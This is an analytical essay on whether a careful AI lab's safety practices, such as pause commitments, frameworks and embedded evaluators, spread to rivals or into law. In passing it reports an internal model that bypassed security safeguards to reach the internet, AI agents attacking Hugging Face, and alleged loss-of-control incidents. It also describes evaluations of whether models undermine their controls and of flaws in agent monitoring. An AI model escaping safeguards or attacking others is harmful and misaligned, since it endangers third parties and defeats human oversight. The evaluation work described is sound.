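The rival's previous move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. For a player who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The link with position in the race was less clear. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 27% or 34% higher for each step behind, depending on the version of the analysis. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and only just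 (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the other). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

Participants who were behind tended to take more risks, but the title overstates the evidence. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

If the findings apply to AI companies, they support slowing down. Participants in the experiment tended to be more cautious when they had seen their opponent make a safe move and when they were ahead, and a lab that slows down puts its rival in both positions. But each participant had only one opponent. In a race among five labs, a company that sees one competitor slow down still has three others that have not.

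### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to stop, even if no other lab did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the commitment always had an exception. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

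Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise altogether. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The race models don't settle whether that forecast is right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the remaining teams become slightly safer when one withdraws. To conclude that a pause would leave the world worse off, Anthropic also has to show that its place at the frontier does some good that the pause would end. Its defensive release of Claude Mythos Preview is decent evidence that it does, but a delay of a few weeks would not end that kind of work.

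An appendix replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
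- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety. It will delay as needed until it does.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay.

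Neither promise to delay would apply in the five-lab example, because the careful lab has no lead over its four equals and the four do not have strong safeguards. A delay under the first promise uses up the lead that triggers it, so the delay can't outlast that lead. Yudkowsky's 2017 plan had the same limit, which is why he wanted such a long lead.

Karnofsky says these commitments signal Anthropic's intentions but are not a robust solution to the coordination problem. A company can learn little about its competitors' safeguards, or about models they are still training or using only internally. He worries that a firmer promise could force a very damaging halt that nobody thought was a good idea.

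### Warning or false alarm

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives several reasons for not promising to pause alone. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company is more persuasive in calling for a general slowdown when it is ahead, because an offer to stop competing is most credible when it comes from the leader.

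Another of Karnofsky's reasons is the "grey zone", where a company can prove neither safety nor danger. Anthropic's old policy implied stopping at the start of that zone. Karnofsky thinks that without compelling evidence of danger, outsiders would mostly conclude that Anthropic was raising a false alarm.

The promise also put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models, because staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force a very damaging halt. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is his best-supported reason for dropping the promise, because he saw the pressure himself, while his other reasons are predictions about how outsiders would react. But dropping the promise may not have removed the pressure entirely, given METR's doubts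 in November about the early warning threshold.

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled to outsiders that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They think Anthropic would not have the same effect if it admitted an unacceptable risk in a report and carried on. They still prefer the new policy on balance, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

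The two sides have different situations in mind. Williams and Freund describe a company that believes the danger is serious, while Karnofsky describes one that merely can't rule it out. A pause might persuade a government in the first case but look like a false alarm in the second. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances. He has a document about what they might be, but while it stays private, outsiders can't use it to judge whether those circumstances have arrived.

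### The slowdowns of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately that frontier development should slow down. Elon Musk also supported the idea, while President Trump was sceptical.

OpenAI did pause that month, but an accident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause, which also covered evaluation of those models, put it at a real competitive disadvantage (第一财经, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026).

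There is little sign that Anthropic slowed down in response to OpenAI's pause. METR's October assessment described faster progress than a year earlier, but much of the increase came from AI itself, so it doesn't show that Anthropic sped up because OpenAI had paused. OpenAI stayed near the front, with GPT-6.2 Astra still roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Some of what OpenAI lost by pausing may appear only in later models.

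Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in a second essay by Amodei. It had moved its next model's pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

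The halt was only partial. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in notes that UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes. Even so, six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Amodei says the leading US labs are usually only a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month gap.

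Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help improve its successors. The gap between the two figures gives a rough idea of how much more caution he thinks is possible when competitors must do the same.

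Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own within hours. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate protections before moving to the next level. Neither Lotz nor UA.News reports a new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's, although OpenAI could fairly reply that it had already paused in September.

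As part of its proposal, OpenAI plans to track how capable its models are by publishing regular results for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A limit on capability needs some such measure, or nobody can check whether a company has exceeded it. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing exactly how close a rival is gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. That risk would matter less if the limit were binding. The labs also currently calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes, so a comparison between them would be hard to trust.

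An agreement between the labs to slow down might avoid some of these difficulties, but it could break competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Until somebody settles that question, labs that want to slow down may have to do so alone.

Anthropic's delay is a reasonable test of Karnofsky's fear of a false alarm, because the company could not point to an accident or proof of high risk. Its largest rival publicly agreed with much of its case. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The delay may have had nothing to do with the rise, since a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index the same day, but investors evidently did not panic. Karnofsky had said the right choice would depend on the political situation, which had changed considerably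 since February because AI agents had attacked outside organisations.

The evidence that a pause spurs others to act is also weak. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions, but these had been growing before Anthropic announced its delay. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the case for slowing down, though his company would probably sell fewer chips if labs trained fewer models.

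A pause is a convincing sign that a lab cares about safety partly because it is expensive for a lab that doesn't. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news outlet Semafor, argues that slowing down may suit the labs financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, a short delay is weaker evidence of concern for safety than it appears. A longer one would be better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress, but by early December it was too soon to know whether it would.

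### How far the rivals would have to respond

In the worked example, each of the four rivals has a 10% risk and the careful lab has a 2% risk. If a delay lowers the careful lab's risk to 1.5%, the total risk under the any-failure rule falls from 35.7% to 35.4%. That gain disappears if the rivals rush to take advantage of the delay and each one's risk rises to just over 10.1%. If they instead follow the careful lab's example enough to lower each one's risk to 9.9%, the gain almost doubles.

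Slowing down looks worse under the winner-only rule, because the delay also reduces the careful lab's chance of winning. If that chance falls from 20% to 15% and the rivals share the difference, the total risk rises from 8.4% to 8.7%, even though the careful lab has become safer. Each rival's risk would have to fall to about 9.6% to offset this increase. Under the best-shot rule, a delay can leave defenders with weaker tools for a while, which matters most if a rival's new model reaches attackers in the meantime.

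A six-week delay probably makes little difference unless it comes just before one lab takes a decisive lead. A much longer delay could remove the lab from the frontier. Karnofsky thinks that defences against state-backed thieves might require a pause of years, while Anthropic's rivals are only months away. While the lab was out of the race, the right comparison would be the world with no fifth lab. Total risk in that world is slightly lower under the any-failure rule and higher under the winner-only rule, before counting the loss of the lab's research and defensive work.

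## Whether rivals copy the lab's practices

A safety practice that rivals adopt can keep their risk lower for years, long after a six-week delay would have ended. In the worked example, cutting every rival's risk by one percentage point lowered the overall risk by 2.9 points under the any-failure rule. Nobody can observe such a cut, so the case for a race to the top depends mostly on whether rivals visibly adopt the careful lab's practices.

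### A test for influence

Two labs can end up with the same practice without either having copied the other. An accident may have frightened both, or a government may have asked both for the same thing. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Who acted first? It may have been an outside group that designed the practice before any lab used it.
2. How soon did the others follow? A rival that moves within months, after years of doing nothing, is probably responding to something, though perhaps not to the other lab.
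3. Did they copy the substance or only the label? The substance is usually the part that costs time, money or secrecy.
4. What else could explain the change? Governments, customers, staff and outside groups such as METR all put pressure on the labs directly.

Shared details are better evidence of copying than shared aims. Any developer that worries about biological weapons might decide to test whether its models could help someone make them, but two developers are less likely to come up with the same unusual exception to a rule independently.

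How much credit the careful lab deserves depends largely on the fourth question, whether its rivals would have adopted the practice anyway. If there is a 70% chance that all four would have, the expected gain from the lab's example drops from 2.9 points to about 0.9. Even if they would have, the lab deserves some credit if it led them to adopt the practice sooner or in a stricter form.

### How the frameworks spread

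Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework when it released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since. OpenAI was the quickest to follow. It said in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy, and it published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, three months after Anthropic. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

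Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks early that February, though xAI's was only a draft.

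The Paris deadline explains the timing of those four much better than Anthropic's example does, since Anthropic's policy had been public for more than sixteen months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted before the Seoul announcement, so Anthropic is more likely to have influenced them. But OpenAI may also have been responding to the British government, which had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its first AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI announced its plans in the week before that summit. METR also deserves some credit, because it had introduced the concept.

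Anthropic may still have had more influence than these dates suggest. Governments could more easily ask 16 companies for a framework once a few companies had shown what one looked like. Williams and Freund also say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which is direct evidence that it influenced their content. Anthropic probably led companies to publish sooner and to write more similar frameworks, but most large developers would have published something after Seoul anyway.

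Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) both signed the commitments in Seoul, but neither is among the twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks. Z.ai later released the poorly guarded GLM-5.2.

### What the frameworks require

| Framework | Thresholds | Safeguards | Promise to stop | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Capability levels, including help with weapons and automated research | Set protections for each level | Implied if the protections were not ready | May relax if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
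| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Weapons, serious sabotage by AI, and automated research | Keeps existing protections; recommends stronger ones to the whole industry | Only under conditions that depend on competitors | Does more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Before release at "High"; during development too at "Critical" | Halts at "Critical" until it has written standards for the safeguards | May relax if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
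| Google DeepMind (2024, revised February 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for misuse and automated research | A recommended security level for each, and a safety argument before release | In 2024, would hold development or deployment, or take other precautions | Since 2025, adoption may depend on whether others do the same |
| Meta (February 2025) | "High" and "critical" risk in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons | No release at "high" until measures reduce the risk | Stops development at "critical" | No explicit clause, but "critical" covers only harms the model would uniquely enable |

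The basic structure spread well, since every framework in the table sets thresholds and ties some action to them. The thresholds also affect releases. In April 2025, OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under version 2 of its framework. In August 2026, it was still checking new models against its "High" threshold and choosing safeguards based on the results.

The promises to stop are much less uniform. If OpenAI halts at "Critical", it can resume once it has written the missing standards and met them. Google DeepMind's 2024 version let it take other precautions instead of stopping. Meta made the plainest promise, but it applied only if the model would enable an attack that nothing else enabled, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's was equally dangerous. FLI's panel later found that all three companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

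Having a framework is therefore poor evidence that a rival is careful. xAI has one and still failed FLI's index.

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

The second practice spread much faster. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access", which is very close to Anthropic's description. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", observe models during training and speak directly to staff.

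Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published seven principles for this work, one of which gave companies time to fix problems before assessors published them.

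A same-day promise looks like a clear case of one lab following another, but the practice itself is older than Amodei's essay:

- METR had asked for formal arrangements years earlier. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had run informal tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no guaranteed access to either.
- The US government's AI Safety Institute made testing agreements with both companies. In 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly tested a Claude model before release, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes.
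- In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI published its results that August.
- By October 2025 METR (2025) had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, working from both the redacted and the unredacted draft.
- The following month, OpenAI set out its own approach to outside testing in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

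OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Amodei proposed it. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the terms were restrictive. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

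METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI that summer. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but admitted that while writing their report they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its report without anyone asking it to.

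### The argument over what evaluators may publish

The promises proved hard to turn into contracts. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to a Reuters report in the Indian Express that cited two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

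Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of anyone's report.

A fact about how a lab trains its models may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the models are dangerous, which is a real problem for companies. It doesn't justify letting companies control evaluators' conclusions, because evaluators can usually state those without revealing the secret.

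By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 14 October METR published its own proposed terms, which included private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its arrangements the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
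- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
- METR is in the third tier, which adds access like an employee's to similar publication rights.

METR's six people cannot see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it when a question requires it.

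These terms come close to Amodei's pledge for METR but fall well short of it for SecureBio. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first evaluator Anthropic announced, but in October it too had more limited access than METR. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports, but thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run. METR uses its own funds, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

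Even with good access, outside evaluators may be too few to audit a lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of them. His point about coverage is fair, because a team that finds nothing wrong can vouch only for the material it had time to read.

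### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI gives each one a specific task:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
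- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to assess the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and receives saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points this out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

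*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

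| Assessor and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from one large training run | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
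| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Controls its report but must leave out internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI is doing this at all and calls the assessors good choices, but he concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement the leading companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks this looks like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

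The most serious shortfall is in access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to NPR's report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

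OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. OpenAI does at least allow its assessors to describe these limits, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

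EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users. This may only be a harsher description of the November terms.

### The October dismissals

Evaluators learn a great deal from staff who are willing to talk, so a dispute at OpenAI in the weeks between the promise and the contracts is directly relevant to how much the promise was worth. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators.

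The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

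OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which says that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. The statement also says that OpenAI agreed with the letter on monitoring its models and was finalising contracts with assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, although OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

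Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. It signed the contracts six weeks later, which counts against the fear that it would drop the evaluators altogether. But whichever account is true, employees who watched three colleagues lose their jobs after an argument about outside organisations may have good reason to say less to the next evaluator. Korbak said in November that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

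### How much of this was Anthropic's influence

Anthropic passes the first two parts of the test on the promise. Amodei spoke first, and Altman answered within hours in similar words. Anthropic does less well on the practice, because OpenAI had already run an embedded evaluation and published a policy on outside testing.

Several other causes pushed OpenAI the same way. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had an urgent reason to reassure people whatever Anthropic did. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter demanding that embedded evaluators be meaningfully independent. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. The White House Accord called for independent assessments that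 month. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit is probably the least important cause, because OpenAI must have negotiated its contracts before the suit.

OpenAI would therefore probably have invited some evaluators in by the end of 2026 even without Anthropic. Anthropic's more distinctive contribution was to set a standard for what "embedded" should mean. Critics who said OpenAI's terms fell short were comparing them with a promise Altman had made in reply to Amodei, and METR had already obtained better terms at Anthropic.

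Some evidence suggests that the standard changed what labs let outside evaluators say about redactions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Anthropic later agreed that METR could challenge redactions in public. By November, Apollo could explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce could say publicly if they had significantly affected its own. But METR and Redwood had wanted more openness after the summer pilot regardless of the standard, and they deserve some of the credit. They also appear to have influenced Anthropic, which softened its position in the same week that organizations in their field were setting out their terms.

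### Whether loosening spreads too

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and introduced risk reports. Williams and Freund feared that others would use the dropped promise as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They worried most about companies that would do so without adding anything like the risk reports.

Some of the loosening that FLI recorded happened before version 3.0, so version 3.0 cannot have caused it. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that let it lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

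Anthropic widened its emergency exception in October 2024, before Google DeepMind or OpenAI had a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one four months later, and OpenAI did so after six. Such an unusual detail suggests copying, and on timing alone the evidence is about as strong as the evidence that OpenAI copied the framework itself. Anyone who credits Anthropic with spreading the frameworks should accept that it may also have helped spread the exception.

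The companies could have reached the exception separately, since each had the same commercial reason to want one. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a strong open model in January 2025, which gave every American lab a reason to worry about less careful competitors. The clauses also set different conditions. Anthropic said it would press the US government to act if it ever used its exception, while OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

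It is still unclear whether version 3.0 led anyone to loosen a framework. FLI's finding doesn't establish what caused each change, and OpenAI's use of its "High" threshold in August shows that it kept the threshold, but not that it kept every promise attached to it.

Version 3.0 could also do harm if rivals copied its structure. Williams and Freund note that the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if others did not keep up. For the strongest safeguards, Version 3.0 starts from a lower level and rises if others act or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If two equally capable labs both adopted the old structure, each would start with strong safeguards, see that the other had them too, and have no reason to relax. Under the new structure, each would start with weaker safeguards and wait for the other to strengthen its own.

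Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards of similar cost works in the opposite direction, and Williams and Freund encourage other labs to make the same promise. If all five labs in the example made it, a cheap improvement at any one of them would tend to spread to the rest, but some lab would still have to go first with an expensive one.

### Which practices spread

Rivals have most readily copied practices that leave their options open. A company can publish a framework without delaying a model, and revise the framework later. It can invite evaluators for six weeks, choose what they see and redact what it considers secret. These practices still have some value. A written threshold gives staff and journalists something to hold the company to, and an evaluator with narrow access may find a serious flaw. METR and Redwood found several in OpenAI's monitoring system during the summer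 pilot, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards.

The practices that would make a company lose its position have hardly spread. No framework in the comparison contains an unconditional promise to stop that is clearly still in force. Anthropic itself now treats protection against state-backed thieves as a joint task for the whole industry. Anthropic has let evaluators from one nonprofit talk freely with its employees, and OpenAI has so far declined to do the same.

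The safety filters that Anthropic made cheap fall somewhere between these groups, because a rival can adopt them without losing much speed or secrecy but has to keep working on them.

Which rivals copy a practice matters as much as the practice itself. Even one rival copying it helps against accidents, but if only OpenAI copies it, the practice does little to prevent misuse while attackers can download Z.ai's open models.

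## Whether the lab's practices become law and technical standards

A company that ignores the careful lab's example may still respond to a fine or a ban. This matters most under the weakest-link rule, where one rival that refuses to improve cancels out the reforms of all the others. Only a binding minimum standard is likely to make that rival improve.

A law that leaves out one rival still reduces the risk of accidents, but it does nothing against misuse. In the worked example, if the law cuts the accident risk from 10% to 9% at each of three of the four rivals, the total under the any-failure rule falls from 35.7% to 33.5%. The value of turning a lab's practices into law therefore depends on which labs the law covers and how much it requires of them.

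### How a practice becomes a rule

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, partly with legislation in mind. He hoped that a lab would adopt a precaution and stay in business, showing that the precaution was feasible and affordable. Legislators or a standards body would then write it into law or a technical standard, and rivals would have to comply whether or not they thought it was useful.

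*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the officials its author has dealt with "care enormously" about which precautions are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. It concludes that a law can much more easily require what developers already do than something nobody does yet, but adds that this may not stay true if the politics change.

His hopes for this route have become more modest. He once thought that if enough companies called an ambitious safeguard desirable, a law requiring it would become more likely. He now puts more weight on precautions that companies actually carry out and that don't slow them down. That favours measures like Anthropic's cheap safety filters much more than protection against state-backed thieves, which no lab has shown to be affordable.

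### What lawmakers took from the frameworks

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of labs' practices becoming law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The AGORA database of AI laws has the full text, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature's reasoning was close to Karnofsky's account. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and it concluded that the state had to make reporting mandatory.

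The main clause requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them;
- applies safeguards based on the results, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
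- protects unreleased models from theft.

The list closely resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The law's main addition is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

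The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as published by the State Senate, repeats the California finding almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by the two laws as identical. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also makes large developers register and share the cost of the office that oversees them. California's law, unlike New York's, protects whistleblowers.

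Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and also requires independent audits of whether companies comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. SB 53 makes a company describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how involved they were with each new model, but it doesn't require an audit.

Williams and Freund also count the EU's AI Act among the laws that company frameworks helped to shape. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets binding duties under the Act. Signatories commit to adopt a safety framework with defined levels of risk, and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Act presumes that a model needs these precautions once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations,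 a tenth of the American figure, whatever the company's revenue.

| Law or code | Whom it binds | When | Penalty or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
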